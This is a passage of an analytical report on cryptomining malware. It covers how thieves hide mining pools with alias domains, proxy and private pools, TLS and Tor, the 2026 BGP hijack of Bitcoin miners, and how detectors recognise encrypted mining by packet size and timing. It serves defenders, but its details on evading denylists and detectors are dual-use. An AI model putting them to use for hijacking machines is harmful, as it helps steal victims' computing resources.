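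| Address and port against a denylist | Flow records and a list that needs frequent updates; cheap | An unlisted server, or IPv6 where the monitoring ignores it | Another service on the same address, or a cloud address with a new owner |
| Stratum words in packets | Packet content, or at least the first bytes; expensive on fast lines | Encryption, or a changed message format | The Electrum wallet, if the rule uses only general words |
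| Server name in the TLS handshake | The first message of each connection; moderate | An empty or false name, or Encrypted Client Hello | An unrelated site with "pool" or "mine" in its name |
| Certificate in the TLS handshake | The server's reply at the start; moderate | TLS 1.3, or a certificate with an uninformative name | A pool's website that shares a certificate with its mining servers |

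## How miners hide the pool with proxies and encryption

Many organisations look for miners with only two of these checks, a denylist of pools and a search for unencrypted Stratum, according to Shi and colleagues. To get past both, a thief has to hide the pool's name and address and the text of the messages. Alias domains, proxy pools and private pools hide the name, the address or both, and TLS hides the text. A general tunnel such as a VPN or Tor can hide all of these at once, because the infected machine connects to the tunnel's server instead of the pool.

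### Alias domains

An alias domain is a harmless-looking domain name that the thief points at a public pool to get past checks on requested domain names. Its DNS entry either names the pool's server (a CNAME record) or gives the server's IP address (an A record).

The alias hides little else. If it is a CNAME record, the DNS answer normally contains the pool's real name. The machine then connects to the pool's own address, which is probably on the denylist, and sends plaintext Stratum messages that include the wallet address. The pool can also close the thief's account once someone reports the wallet.

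But the disguise is cheap. Zhang and colleagues paid between 17 and 93 cents a month for each of the nine domains they registered for an experiment. An alias also lets the thief move every victim to another pool by changing one DNS entry, without touching the malware. One campaign in their data changed its entry repeatedly. In 2020 its domain was first a CNAME for a public Monero pool and later pointed directly to one of that pool's addresses. By 2022 it led to a server that the campaign controlled.

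### Proxy pools and private pools

That last step usually means a proxy pool, a server that the thief places between the victims and another pool. The proxy fetches a job from that pool, divides the work among the victims, collects their shares and submits results under the thief's account. It behaves like an ordinary pool to the victims but looks like one very fast miner to the other pool.

Zhang and colleagues note that a common program for this, XMRig-Proxy, can reduce the number of connections to the outside pool by a factor of up to 256, the number of values one byte can take. If the proxy gives each machine on a connection its own value for one byte of Monero's four-byte nonce, the machines don't repeat each other's work, and each still has about 16.8 million nonces to try. A machine computing 1,000 hashes a second would need more than four and a half hours to use them up, longer than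 any job lasts. The 1,400 victims of the Zephyr campaign described earlier would need only six connections.

The proxy also hides the thief's wallet address. Infected machines can log in to the proxy with any label, because only the proxy's own login to the outside pool needs the real account. As Antiy's *2022 Active Mining Trojan Review* points out, investigators then can't simply look up the thief's totals on a public pool's website. They first have to get the wallet address from the proxy or the outside pool, and the thief can change the address on the proxy server at any time.

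A proxy does not change the messages between the victim and its server, so if they are unencrypted, searching for Stratum's words works just as well. In a network with 50 infected machines, the defender would also see 50 long connections to the same unfamiliar address, which is suspicious in itself.

The server needed to run a proxy is a small expense. Zhang and colleagues paid 40 dollars a month to rent the servers for their experiment. They estimated that 134 Monero campaigns together earned about 84,800 dollars a month, or 633 dollars each on average. This rough estimate assumes that every victim computes 1,000 hashes a second without stopping between its first and last DNS lookup. Even a third of the average income would cover the rent.

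A proxy's greater weakness is that all the victims depend on one server. A defender who blocks its address stops every infected machine on the network at once, unless the malware has a second pool to fall back on. The hosting company can shut the server down, and the outside pool can ban it. Akamai got one attacker's proxy banned and cut the hash rate of a six-year-old operation from 3.3 million to zero. Paganini reported in *Disrupting the operations of cryptocurrency mining botnets* (2025) that the older remedies, asking pools for bans and taking down servers, are slow.

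A thief can avoid depending on an outside pool by running a private pool, which has its own link to the blockchain and creates its own jobs. No outside operator can then ban the account, and no public page lists its totals. But the thief has to keep a blockchain node up to date, and income arrives only when one of the victims finds a whole block. A small operation could wait a long time for that, which is the problem pools were invented to solve. In the statistics that Zhang and colleagues cite, private pools accounted for only a small part of pool hash rate. A victim's traffic looks the same whether the server is a proxy pool or a private pool, so their measurements group the two together.

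### TLS and general tunnels

TLS hides Stratum's text but not the pool's address, so a denylist still catches a miner that connects over TLS to a listed public pool. If the miner connects over TLS to an unlisted proxy instead, neither the denylist nor a search for Stratum text in the traffic detects it.

A thief can encrypt mining traffic easily and at almost no cost. Zhang and colleagues examined 757 unadvertised pools that were using TLS on 10 November 2022. Of these, 66.5% had self-signed certificates, which are free and quick to make, and 7.1% had expired ones. Such certificates don't prove who runs the server, but a thief who only wants to hide the traffic has little need for that proof. Carelessly made certificates can help investigators. The team found 39 with the name "caocao.cao" and the same public key, which suggests a single operator. Another 17 had the name "mining.pool".

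A VPN or Tor hides the pool's address as well as the text of the traffic from a defender on the victim's network. A VPN encrypts a machine's traffic and sends it to the VPN's server, which passes it on. Tor sends it through several relays run by volunteers, so that no single relay has the addresses of both ends. The defender sees only a long connection to a VPN server or a Tor relay. On a company network, that connection can attract more attention than one to an unknown web server, and many firewalls block it.

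Tor's delay would hardly reduce the thief's income. A new Monero block appears about every two minutes, so learning of each one a second late wastes less than 1% of the work. The practical drawbacks are the extra software on the victim's machine and one more service that can fail.

| Method | What the defender loses | What the defender can still see | Cost to the thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alias domain | The pool's name in the DNS request | The pool's address, Stratum text and wallet | A domain name; the pool can still ban the wallet |
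| Proxy pool | The outside pool's name and address, usually the wallet | An unlisted address, Stratum text | A server on which all victims depend |
| Private pool | The same, along with any account at an outside pool | An unlisted address, Stratum text | A server, a blockchain node and irregular income |
| TLS | All Stratum text, including the wallet | The address, packet sizes and times, usually the server name | Almost nothing |
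| VPN or Tor | The pool's address and all text | A long connection to the tunnel | Extra software, some delay, and traffic that many workplaces forbid |

### The search for unadvertised pools

To find out how common hidden pools are, Zhang and colleagues searched for the servers directly. Each day from 24 May to 31 October 2022, they took every address and port pair that appeared in one internet provider's flow records, 21.4 million on average, and sent each one login messages in three Stratum dialects, with and without TLS. Each day's scan took ten hours.

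In the first stage, 32 ports accounted for more than 80% of the activity, so the team scanned the entire IPv4 internet on those ports between 3 and 26 November. Scanning all 65,535 ports would have required about 2,000 times as much work.

To remove the public pools, they then used a public resolver's archive of past DNS answers to find the domains that had pointed to each address. They visited 5,600 websites, but only 654 returned a page. A classifier looked for eleven typical words, such as "miner" and "payout". Of the 654 sites, 112 belonged to public pools. A manual check found that the classifier had missed only one pool, whose home page had no text.

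| Source | Unadvertised services | IP addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Flow records | 5,534 | 1,221 |
| Internet-wide scan | 6,467 | 1,820 |
| Both together | 7,629 | 2,113 |

The scan added 2,095 services, and the flow records contributed 1,162 that the scan had missed. The total of 7,629 equals the sum of the counts for the three dialects, so a server that accepts all three appears to be counted three times. The number of separate machines is probably closer to 2,113.

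Not every unadvertised pool is criminal. A pool counted as unadvertised if it had no public website about mining, so a lawful company's private pool or a hobbyist's proxy would also be included. Security products had flagged fewer than a quarter of the addresses as malicious. Some of the rest surely serve malware that nobody has reported, but the scan cannot show how many.

The servers were in 59 countries. The United States had the most, with 30%, followed by China with 22%, nearly all in Hong Kong. Blocking a few unusual countries would therefore achieve little. Searching domain names for mining words or coin names would not do much better, because only 5.9% of the 17,488 domains of unadvertised pools contained one, compared with 93.0% of public pools' domains.

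In the resolver's archive, a third of these domains were active for less than a day and nearly half for less than ten days, while more than half of public pools' domains were active for over a year. These lifetimes run from the first recorded lookup to the last, so a domain that existed for months but was looked up only once at that resolver would count as lasting less than a day. Some of the very short lifetimes may therefore reflect domains with few victims.

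### How many of them security products recognised

The two kinds of pool differed most in how often security products flagged them. Zhang and colleagues also separated out domains that had earlier pointed to a public pool.

| Kind of pool or domain | Domains flagged | IP addresses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Public pool | 91.6% of 2,442 | 82.5% of 504 |
| Once a CNAME alias of a public pool | 75.5% of 45 | 96.3% of 27 |
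| Once pointed to a public pool's address | 64.8% of 122 | 69.6% of 79 |
| Self-owned server | 4.0% of 17,321 | 20.6% of 2,113 |

A self-owned server offered far more protection than an alias, which offered some. Part of the gap comes from how the categories are defined, since security companies can copy public pools' addresses from the pools' websites. But the gap is large enough to show that a denylist built from published addresses will miss most unadvertised pools, even if it is up to date.

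Products recognised these proxy pools' addresses five times as often as their names, probably because each address had about eight names on average and many of those names were gone within days. A defender who identifies a proxy pool should therefore record its address as well as its name, even though names are easier to keep current for public pools.

Miners may be better protected than these rates suggest. The paper attributes the rates to a partner company, but the totals match its figures from VirusTotal, a service that combines more than 70 antivirus engines, so both probably come from the same data. An address counted as recognised if just one engine flagged it. An organisation that relies on a single product would presumably recognise fewer addresses.

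TLS was also common among the unadvertised pools, with 51.5% offering it. Only 7.5% answered both encrypted and unencrypted requests. If both percentages refer to the same set of pools, about 44% accepted only encrypted connections, and searching their traffic for Stratum keywords would find nothing. Products had flagged 9.6% of the pools with TLS, compared with 23.3% of unadvertised pools overall.

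Zhang and colleagues call TLS the most effective of the disguises they studied, but the low rate could have another cause. Operators who encrypt may also be more careful in other ways, and lawful operators have their own reasons to encrypt. A fair test would compare the same pools before and after they introduced TLS.

Even when a pool offers TLS, few of its victims may use it. The team grouped the malicious pools into 439 campaigns by shared addresses, domains and certificate keys, and 238 of these had at least one pool with TLS. They contrast this with a 2021 study that found no TLS in mining malware. But in their example of extensive TLS use, a campaign by the 8220 Gang, the encrypted Monero pool had just over 100,000 lookups, while the campaign had about a billion in total. If both numbers cover the same period, that is about one lookup in 10,000, and many victims may have kept sending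 unencrypted Stratum to servers that supported TLS.

The study has other limits. The team chose which ports to scan using sampled records of one provider's customers, which would favour busy servers. It did not search IPv6 and could not recognise custom message formats, which it argues are rare because the thief would have to reprogram both the miner and the pool. All the measurements date from 2022.

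Its evidence that thieves are abandoning aliases is weaker than it looks, because the team found the campaigns through the campaigns' own servers in 2022 and would have missed any gang that had stayed with aliases throughout. Among the campaigns it found, the share with a self-owned server rose from 84.1% in 2018 to 98.2% in 2022, and the share with CNAME aliases fell from 9.6% to 2.1%.

### Earlier studies of mining malware

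Two earlier projects started from the malware instead of the servers. *Botcoin* (Huang and colleagues, 2014) studied botnets that mined Bitcoin and, according to Zhang and colleagues, found hidden pools in 26% of its samples. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2019) analysed about 4.5 million samples from 2007 to 2019, of which 1.2 million were malicious miners. They extracted wallets and pool addresses from the programs, partly by running them, and used them to group the samples into campaigns. They also found aliases of public pools and mining proxies.

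Hidden pools were therefore in use long before 2022. It is harder to say whether they have become more common, because the studies count different things. A malware sample proves which pool a criminal intended to use, but a proxy hides the wallet that would link one sample to another. An internet scan finds servers that do not appear in any sample, but it also finds servers unrelated to crime. Neither method measures the share of victims that connect through a hidden pool, which would be the most useful figure for a defender.

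### How recent campaigns connect

Some campaigns reported in the past year or so still connect openly to public pools. Hive Pro's *ShadowRay Strikes Back* lists `pool.supportxmr.com` and `gulf.moneroocean.stream` among the signs of infection for ShadowRay 2.0, a November 2025 campaign against servers that distribute AI computing work. The one-line DNS rule for SupportXMR described earlier would catch a machine that looked up the first domain.

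Others combine a public pool with a server of their own. In March 2026 the internet-scanning company Censys found a campaign against machines running ComfyUI, a program for generating images with AI. According to Censys' *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* (2026), the malware, GHOST, was configured with two Monero pools. The first was the public pool Kryptex, and the second was a proxy on the attacker's own server, which also distributed the malware. The proxy did not conceal the wallet, because the script contained it in readable form, so the attacker seems to have added the proxy more as a backup than to hide the mining.

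An updated version of GHOST in April blocked about sixteen public pools on each infected machine to cut off rival miners. It used a denylist to refuse connections to the pools' addresses, and payload inspection to discard packets that contained their host names. It left its own pools off the list. It also killed busy processes with connections to typical mining ports. The DNS log might still show a lookup of a rival's pool even though no mining connection followed.

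A campaign that the security company Group-IB described in 2026 hid much more. Its version of XMRig connected to `unable.download`, a name with no mining-related word. It logged in with the campaign label `My-V25-GEN-26` instead of the wallet address that a Monero miner normally gives. This suggests a proxy or private pool configured with the payout address. The malware could also connect to built-in IP addresses. This avoids DNS and therefore sinkholes, which are resolvers that return a false address for a blocked name.

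One of its options selects a pool on the local network, and the example given is `192.168.0.1`, an address reserved for internal use. The option would let one infected machine relay traffic for the others, though Group-IB does not report such a relay. With a relay, a sensor at the edge of the network would detect only one miner, and finding the rest would require records from inside the network.

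The miner also gave its program name as "Java/Agent" instead of XMRig. Group-IB considers this effective camouflage among web traffic, but that seems overstated. The researchers found ordinary Stratum messages in the machine's memory, so on an unencrypted connection, a rule that looks for the login and share formats would still match them, and the false name would defeat only rules that depend on the name XMRig.

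The most recent case uses Tor for a different purpose. *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an operation that Elastic Security Labs observed in late October. The operation's control program, SANSAR, receives commands through Tor and starts one of two miners, depending on whether it will use the processor or the graphics card. The kit includes lyrebird, a tool for reaching Tor from networks that block it. The commands can change the miner's settings, so the operators could switch pools without exposing a control server.

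The miners are separate programs with their own settings, so they could still send shares directly to a pool even when commands travel over Tor. A defender who sees Tor traffic should therefore look for a second, steadier connection from the same machine. SANSAR also installs software that hides entries from the machine's own list of connections, which makes router or firewall records more trustworthy than that list.

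The older botnet that Trend Micro described in 2021 already combined Tor with custom pools. Markovic reported in *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (2026) that a newer botnet, PoeLLM, hides the addresses of its control servers in a poem on the code-sharing site GitHub and reads them from there. Blocking the control servers is therefore a separate task from blocking the pool.

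### Why lawful miners are encrypting too

People who mine on their own hardware have a different reason to encrypt. In November 2026 attackers diverted Bitcoin miners' unencrypted connections and stole their work. Braiins, which runs the pool formerly called Slush Pool, published its findings on 25 November in *SECURITY ALERT*.

The first signs were strange share difficulties on three machines in Brazil. The machines lost their connection and reconnected to the same name and IP address, and the difficulty then rose in steps to 536,870,912. At that level, a machine computing 100 trillion hashes a second would need about 6.4 hours to find one share, instead of the usual half a minute or so. The machines kept working at full speed, but their owner's page at the pool showed no hash rate. Braiins checked 30 days of records and found that its pool had never sent such a value.

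| Dates in November | Main region | Episodes | Size of each | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–12 | Latin America | 19 | 120 to 400 mining sites | 1.5 minutes to 3 hours |
| 16 | Brazil | 1, with a full packet capture | 3 miners in the capture | 3 minutes |
| 20 | Europe | 4 | 1,050 to 1,600 mining sites | 6 to 49 minutes |

The attackers used the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), through which networks announce the addresses they can reach. When announcements overlap, routers use the one that covers the smallest block of addresses. According to CoinLab's *Braiins* (2026), the attackers falsely announced a block of 256 addresses that included the pool's, and networks that accepted the announcement sent the miners' traffic to an impostor. The impostor acted as a proxy pool that the miners had not chosen. It accepted any username and password, passed on real jobs from another large pool, and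 submitted the miners' shares under the attackers' account.

Checking names or addresses against a list would not have exposed the theft, because both were correct. A miner using unencrypted Stratum version 1 cannot verify that it is connected to the real pool. Braiins recommends Stratum version 2, or version 1 over TLS with software that verifies the pool's certificate. This verification is essential because an impostor can also offer an encrypted connection, using its own certificate. Owners of machines that support neither option can run a small proxy on their own network to make the secure connection.

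Dell SecureWorks had documented a similar theft of about 83,000 dollars in 2014, and Braiins had earlier argued that protection from hijacking would persuade miners to adopt version 2. Eavesdropping is another reason to encrypt. CryptoSlate's *How $800 hardware can sniff Bitcoin miner traffic via satellite* describes how cheaply outsiders can read version 1 traffic sent over satellite links, and reports that encrypting it mainly takes engineers' time. According to Braiins, most of Bitcoin's hash rate still used unprotected version 1 connections at the time of the attacks. False announcements also affected address blocks that host other large pools, and CoinLab reports that some were still active on 22 November, so many operators have an immediate reason to stop using version 1.

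If Bitcoin miners moved to TLS or Stratum V2, payload inspection would become less effective, though not equally for every coin. Searches for Stratum keywords would no longer find those miners, including unauthorised machines that an employee had plugged in at work. Where a site uses a local proxy, the keywords would remain readable between the miners and the proxy but not on the internet connection, so a sensor would need to monitor the local traffic to find them.

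Attackers who mine Monero on hijacked servers could already use TLS, and the Bitcoin thefts give them no new reason to. But if public pools began to close their unencrypted ports, even attackers who don't bother to encrypt now would have to. In Plný's test on the Czech academic network, the system's other methods found only 43% of the mining records where there was no match on Stratum text, which gives a rough idea of how much detection would suffer.

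## Recognising encrypted mining by packet size, timing and order

TLS hides the text of Stratum messages but leaves the size, time and direction of each packet visible. Jobs, shares and confirmations form a pattern in these measurements, so a detector can look for that pattern without reading the content or having a list of pools.

### What encryption leaves visible

*MineShark* (Xi, Fu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the pattern with a sample sequence. Between the job, the share submission and the confirmation, each side sends small TCP packets acknowledging that data has arrived. The table lists the packets in order. Its last column is calculated for TLS 1.3 with its usual ciphers, which add 22 bytes to each message: five for a header, one for the content type and 16 for authentication.

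| Packet | Sender | Size in bytes | Size with TLS 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Pool | 302 | 324 |
| Acknowledgement | Miner | 66 | 66 |
| Share submission | Miner | 217 | 239 |
| Acknowledgement | Pool | 66 | 66 |
| Confirmation | Pool | 105 | 127 |
| Acknowledgement | Miner | 66 | 66 |

In the sample, the miner then submits a second share for the same job, so the last four packets repeat before the next 302-byte job arrives. Encryption adds the same number of bytes to every message and does not change the acknowledgements, which consist only of headers, so the sequence stays as regular as before. TLS 1.3 lets software pad messages to hide their length, but the miner or the pool would have to turn padding on.

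Real sequences can be shorter, because TCP allows the pool to acknowledge a submission in the same packet as the confirmation, which removes the pool's separate 66-byte packet. This seems to be common. In *Cryptomining Traffic Detection via Statistical Filtering and Deep Learning*, Wei, Huang and colleagues found the PSH flag on 89% of the packets that pools sent and on about 11% of packets in other traffic. This visible flag marks data that the receiving program should get immediately. Bare acknowledgements normally lack it, so few of the pools' packets can have been bare acknowledgements.

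Message sizes also vary with the coin and the software. According to *CJ-Sniffer* (Feng, Li and Sisodia, 2022), a job takes at least 285 bytes, a submission usually more than 200, and a login from 75 to 600. Within one connection, however, messages of the same type stay almost the same size. A packet can usually hold about 1,500 bytes. Mining messages all fill less than half of that, while downloads and video fill most of their packets.

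The timing of new jobs depends on the blockchain rather than the miner, so they arrive at a fairly steady rate. Feng and colleagues found that submissions rose in proportion to the hash rate, but a detector can't rely on faster machines submitting more, because pools usually adjust the difficulty for each connection.

### Working from the totals in flow records

The input that takes the fewest resources is the flow record, which contains only totals. In *Detection of Encrypted Cryptomining Malware Connections With Machine and Deep Learning*, Pastor, Mozo and colleagues (2020) tested how well such totals can be used to detect miners. Their first set of inputs had eight numbers: packets per second, bits per second and bits per packet in each direction, plus the ratios of inbound to outbound bits and packets. The second had 51 numbers from Tstat, a program that follows each TCP connection in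 more detail.

They generated the traffic in a laboratory at Telefónica. Three machines mined Monero at real public pools, with and without TLS, while others browsed the web, played video and shared files. The test data had about 16 million records, of which roughly one in 5,000 came from mining. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, was among the best classifiers:

| Input | Mining records missed | Harmless records flagged |
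|---|---|---|
| Eight flow statistics | 393 | 77 |
| 51 Tstat statistics | 33 | 31 |

If one in 5,000 records was a mining record, the test contained about 3,200 of them, so the richer Tstat input cut the share missed from about 12% to 1%. With the eight statistics, the forest missed encrypted mining more often than unencrypted mining. About two thirds of the mining records were encrypted, but about seven eighths of the missed ones were. With the Tstat input, encrypted mining was no harder to detect than unencrypted mining.

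These error rates are very low, but the test was easy. Each experiment lasted an hour, and the three miners reconnected only once an hour, so they can have made only a handful of connections. Most of the thousands of mining records must therefore be repeated measurements of the same connections. The training data also came from the same laboratory and mining programs. Even so, one of the simpler models, a single decision tree, wrongly flagged about 16,000 harmless records in the final test, after being nearly perfect on the validation data.

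An observer can also work out the sizes of individual messages from their total, because only certain combinations add up. Wei and colleagues mention a method by Zhen Yang's team that uses linear Diophantine equations, whose solutions must be whole numbers. A simplified example with the sizes above shows how this can work.

If a record of the miner's outgoing traffic has 10 packets and 1,264 bytes, the packet headers, at 66 bytes each, account for 660 bytes and leave 604 bytes of content. That could be one message of 604 bytes, two of 302 or four of 151, with the remaining packets being acknowledgements, which have no content. If the next record has 13 packets and 1,613 bytes, the same subtraction leaves 755 bytes, which could be one message of 755 bytes or five of 151. Only 151 fits both records, and adding the 66 bytes of headers gives the 217-byte submission. Message sizes vary freely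 in web browsing, so one size is unlikely to keep fitting record after record. TLS would increase the content size from 151 to 173 bytes but would not affect the method.

### Checking for a packet after each new block

MineHunter, a detector from 2021, uses timing alone. As Xi and colleagues describe it, the program follows a coin's blockchain and measures how long the next packet takes to arrive on a connection after each new block. Pools send out new work when a block appears, so this wait should be short every time on a mining connection. MineHunter compares each wait with the connection's average gap between packets and combines the results into a score. At the recommended setting, it flags connections that score above 0.6.

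If a server sends 10 packets at random moments in two minutes, the average gap is 12 seconds, and the chance that a packet arrives within one second after a given block is about 8%. The chance that this happens for five blocks in a row is about three in a million. A connection that shows this pattern is almost certainly related to that blockchain, whatever the size of its packets.

MineHunter's drawback is the wait for enough traffic, which Feng and colleagues put at about two hours. That covers about 60 Monero blocks but only about 12 Bitcoin blocks. The defender also needs a live source of block times for each coin. When Xi and colleagues ran MineHunter on ordinary mining, it missed nearly a quarter of the mining traffic and flagged 9.2% of the harmless traffic. It did worst on connections with few messages, where packets didn't consistently follow new blocks.

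### Comparing delays with those of known miners

CJ-Sniffer, a detector built by Feng and colleagues, first discards empty packets, such as bare acknowledgements, and then checks the sizes of the rest. Most packets must fall within the usual size range for mining, most outgoing packets must be the same size, and most incoming packets must fall within one narrow size range. If a connection passes all three checks, CJ-Sniffer compares the gaps between its incoming packets with those in a stored sample from real miners.

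The comparison uses the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. Let F(x) be the fraction of gaps on the suspicious connection that last at most x seconds, and let G(x) be the same fraction for the known miners. The statistic is the largest difference between the two:

D = max |F(x) − G(x)|, taken over all x

If the connection has *m* gaps and the stored sample has *n*, CJ-Sniffer labels the connection as mining when

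D ≤ √(−ln(α/2) / 2) × √((m + n) / (mn))

Here α is the chance of rejecting a connection whose gaps follow the same distribution as the sample. Feng and colleagues set it at 0.10. With 100 gaps on the connection and 1,000 in the sample, the limit is 0.128. If 40% of the connection's gaps last at most 10 seconds, compared with 25% of the miners' gaps, D is at least 0.15, which is above the limit, so the program classifies the connection as not mining.

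Statisticians normally use this test to show that two samples differ. CJ-Sniffer instead treats the failure to find a difference as a sign of mining, so it raises more false alarms when there is little data. With 25 gaps instead of 100, the limit rises to about 0.25, and many more harmless connections fall below it. Raising α lowers the limit and removes some of these false alarms, but also rejects more real miners. At an α of 0.10, a miner whose gaps follow exactly the right distribution still fails one test in ten.

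Feng and colleagues tested the program with more than 20 times as much harmless traffic as mining traffic. The program was more accurate the longer it monitored a machine. For a slow machine at 500 hashes a second, accuracy was 53% after five minutes and 96% after 55 minutes. For a machine at 3,500 hashes a second, accuracy reached 100% after 15 minutes. Overall, the program needed about 160 packets from a machine to get 95% of its decisions right.

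Once the team had normalised the data, the program could also use a sample of Monero traffic to detect mining of several other coins, including Ethereum and Zcash. The statistic between Monero and each of six of these coins was at most 0.08, and the program found at least 88% of their mining. For Chia, the statistic was 0.37, and the program found only 12% of the mining. Chia miners prove that they have set aside disk space instead of computing hashes, so the timing of their traffic is different.

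Later tests by other teams went less well. When Wei and colleagues applied the same statistic to segments of 25 packets, it missed 23% of mining segments and flagged 21% of harmless ones. They set α to 0.01 because that worked better on their data. With at most 24 gaps per segment, the two distributions can differ by a third at that setting and still count as a match, so many false alarms are to be expected.

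CJ-Sniffer also tries to distinguish hijacked machines from those whose owners are mining. A hijacker's program often gets only the processor time that other programs leave over, so its hash rate fluctuates and its shares arrive unevenly. A small neural network looks for this unevenness in the gaps between outgoing packets. It recognised 91% of hijacked miners when the owner's programs used 40% of the machine, but only 9% when the machine was otherwise idle. On a quiet server, then, the traffic gives almost no indication of whether the owner agreed to the mining. The network might well also mistake an owner who mines on a busy desktop for a hijacker.

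### Averages and the order of packets

Two other detectors, Crypto-Aegis and IoT-Light, summarise packet sizes and delays over a fixed number of packets. Crypto-Aegis calculates the mean and standard deviation of each in a window that moves forward one packet at a time, then passes them to a random forest. IoT-Light, designed for networks of household devices, uses other statistics.

Averaging packet sizes discards their order. The six packets in the table above have a mean size of 137 bytes in any order. Changing the sizes or adding packets also shifts the average, even if jobs, submissions and confirmations still follow one another as before. *Cryptomining Makes Noise* (2019), the paper on Crypto-Aegis, measured how a VPN affects packet sizes and delays. In one set of recordings, packet sizes grew two- to threefold and the delays changed considerably. Bitcoin's traffic changed much less.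 The growth may come mostly from the acknowledgements, since a fixed 70-byte header would more than double a 66-byte packet but add less than a quarter to a 302-byte job.

MineShark, the detector by Xi and colleagues, keeps the order. It writes the packets of a connection into a matrix with four rows, two for sizes and two for delays. The sample sequence gives these first five columns:

| Row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
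|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of packets from the pool | 302 | 66 | 105 | 66 | 105 |
| Size of packets from the miner | 66 | 217 | 66 | 217 | 66 |
| Delay before the pool's next packet | 1.7 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Delay before the miner's next packet | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

The delays in this illustration are much shorter than those at a pool that aims for one share every 30 seconds. The important feature is the repetition, with 66 and 105 alternating until the next job in the first row, and 217 and 66 in the second.

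MineShark passes the full 50-column matrix to a convolutional neural network, which slides small filters across its input and learns which local patterns matter. Each filter in the first layer covers 20 columns at a time, in either the two rows of sizes or the two rows of delays. The second layer combines sizes and delays, and further layers turn the result into a score. MineShark classifies traffic as mining if the score is above 2.

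Each share produces about two packets in each direction, and each job adds one more. At two shares a minute, the first 50-column window fills after roughly ten minutes. That delay is modest for a connection that lasts for hours, but a miner that reconnects every few minutes might never fill a window.

Other detectors decide sooner. *Real time detection of cryptocurrency mining behavior* reports an F1 score of 94.0% from the first 40 seconds of a connection and 98.2% from the first 120. The F1 score combines recall (the share of real mining traffic that a detector flags) with the share of alarms that are correct. The start of a connection includes the login and often the first changes of difficulty, so the method can use more than the steady rhythm of the traffic. But because it needs to see the start, it doesn't help with a miner that has already been running for a week.

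### A comparison on disguised traffic

Xi and colleagues compared all five detectors on the same data. The collection was large in hours but small in the number of separate mining connections:

| Traffic | Connections | Hours | Packets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mining | 75 | 851 | 2.5 million |
| Mining through disguising proxies | 243 | 252 | 1.4 million |
| Mining with manipulated packets | 48 | 48 | 0.2 million |
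| Harmless | 22,582 | 2,325 | 16.4 million |

The ordinary mining traffic came from two published datasets. One contains traffic from malware that mostly mined Monero, and the other contains traffic from people mining several coins on their own machines. The hardware ranged from a Raspberry Pi to servers with graphics cards. The harmless traffic came from one of these datasets and from the team's university network.

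The disguising proxies are general-purpose programs that carry any kind of traffic, and people often use them to get around internet censorship. They are unrelated to the proxy pools described earlier. The team used five. ShadowsocksR can add a random amount of padding to a packet, up to 1,440 bytes, and can insert fake web requests. VMess adds less than 64 bytes of random padding. VLESS and Trojan add a fixed number of bytes and don't change the timing. OpenVPN adds a fixed header and sends extra packets to manage the connection.

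The team created the manipulated traffic by copying a method that other researchers had developed to defeat mining detectors. The method inserts dummy packets at regular intervals, pads real packets by a fixed number of bytes and splits large packets into smaller ones.

Each cell in the table gives the recall, then the share of harmless traffic flagged. For the first two columns of results, the detectors were trained only on ordinary mining. For the last two, they were also trained on traffic from the disguising proxies, but never on manipulated packets. MineHunter needs no training, so it has no separate result for the third column.

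| Detector | Ordinary mining | Unfamiliar disguises | Familiar disguises | Dummy packets, padding and splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CJ-Sniffer | 84.4% / 2.4% | 14.8% / 2.4% | 40.7% / 1.5% | 33.1% / 1.5% |
| MineHunter | 76.5% / 9.2% | 78.8% / 9.2% | – | 75.7% / 3.3% |
| IoT-Light | 98.9% / 3.2% | 89.7% / 85.2% | 94.8% / 6.8% | 45.4% / 87.4% |
| Crypto-Aegis | 87.9% / 0.7% | 67.0% / 0.7% | 96.7% / 2.5% | 89.1% / 2.5% |
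| MineShark | 94.8% / 0.3% | 97.3% / 0.3% | 98.9% / 0.1% | 90.5% / 0.1% |

CJ-Sniffer failed to detect disguised mining traffic mainly because of its first stage. Random padding breaks that stage's rules about uniform packet size, so the program discards the connection before comparing the delays. The extra packets distort the delays in the connections that remain.

The disguises had little effect on MineHunter because it ignores packet sizes. Dummy packets even make detection slightly easier. The extra traffic makes it more likely that some packet will arrive soon after each block, which the program counts as a reaction to the block.

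IoT-Light flagged 85.2% of harmless traffic because, according to Xi and colleagues, the program replaces each measured value with its rank among the values in the data. If the packet sizes present are 66, 105 and 217 bytes, they become 0, 1 and 2. Adding a packet of 89 bytes turns 105 into 2 and 217 into 3. New mining samples in the test therefore changed the numbers for the harmless samples too, and the classifier no longer recognised them. Because the flaw is in this one step, the result is weak evidence against using averages. Crypto-Aegis also uses averages, but without ranking the values, and flagged only 0.7% of harmless traffic.

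Crypto-Aegis, which uses averages, missed a third of the mining traffic disguised in ways it had not been trained on, but found 96.7% after training on those disguises. On manipulated packets it came within two percentage points of MineShark. It still raised more false alarms, flagging 2.5% of harmless traffic compared with MineShark's 0.1%.

Keeping the packets in order helps most when the disguise is new. Padding changes the sizes in MineShark's matrix but not the delays, each dummy packet shifts later entries by one column, and a split packet takes up two columns. In each case, much of the repetition remains. Xi and colleagues also tested a simpler model, which they keep as a backup in case the graphics card fails. It uses only statistics over a window of time, and it detected 99.1% of ordinary mining but only 18.1% of mining with all three manipulations.

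These figures need some caution because MineShark's developers ran the comparison themselves and had to reimplement CJ-Sniffer and Crypto-Aegis from the published descriptions. A mistake in that work would make a rival look worse. They also added the disguised traffic to the existing test data. If that data still included ordinary mining, the figures for disguised traffic cover both kinds, and CJ-Sniffer's recall on disguised traffic alone was below 14.8%. The OpenVPN recordings contained only mining because the team had kept other programs out of the tunnel. On a machine whose VPN also carries browsing and email, the outer connection would mix all of it together.

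Wei and colleagues, who were also promoting a detector of their own, later tested MineShark's network on other data. With the weights that Xi and colleagues had published, the network missed 4.4% of mining windows, or 15% after manipulation. When Wei and colleagues trained the same network on traffic they had collected, it missed more than half, even without manipulation. The test had only 158 mining windows, so 4.4% is seven misses, but the gap between the two versions is far too large to be chance. The variety of the training traffic seems to matter at least as much as the network's design.

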